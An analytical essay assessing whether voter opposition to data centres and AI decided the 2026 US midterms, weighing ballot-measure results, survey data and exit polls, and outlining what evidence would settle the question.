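Voters acted most clearly on AI in local ballot measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers first published in The Conversation, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Because people voted on the question itself, the results are better evidence of willingness to act than any poll. The count is slightly too high because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Supporters can also choose to propose measures limiting data centres where they expect to win.

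The measures are weak evidence of attitudes toward superintelligence. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use might have no objection to the AI it runs.

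The article also suggests that opposition to data centres helped Democrats win. Among people who opposed them, 48% intended to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. Much of this gap would exist anyway, because 76% of Democrats opposed data centres, compared with 52% of Republicans. But opponents were still more inclined to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

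This correlation could have arisen in several ways. Opposition to data centres may have led some people to vote Democratic. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so people who already planned to vote for them may have adopted their position. Anger at President Trump, who strongly supported building data centres, could also have led people both to oppose them and to vote Democratic. The researchers write only that Republicans' ties to the industry "may have contributed" to their losses, a more cautious claim than the headline makes.

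CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the result, attributing it to frustration with the economy and calling the election a referendum on Trump. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still predominantly voted Republican, so the issue can't have outweighed their other reasons.

Advocacy groups, companies and candidates that campaigned on AI have a reason to say it decided races, since politicians listen to those with a reputation for moving votes. An exit poll can't confirm such a claim, because pollsters interview people once, after they have made up their minds. Polls that ask people to recall an earlier vote may miscount how many switched parties because, as a column in the National Memo (2026) points out, voters tend to misremember whom they chose last time if that person has disappointed them.

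To show convincingly that the issue of AI won an election, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after a candidate took a position on it, or compare similar districts where candidates did and didn't campaign on it. Without such evidence, a sponsor's claim that it did deserves about as much trust as any advertisement. There is much better evidence that majorities in both parties didn't want a data centre near them, and that many voted accordingly when the question was on the ballot.
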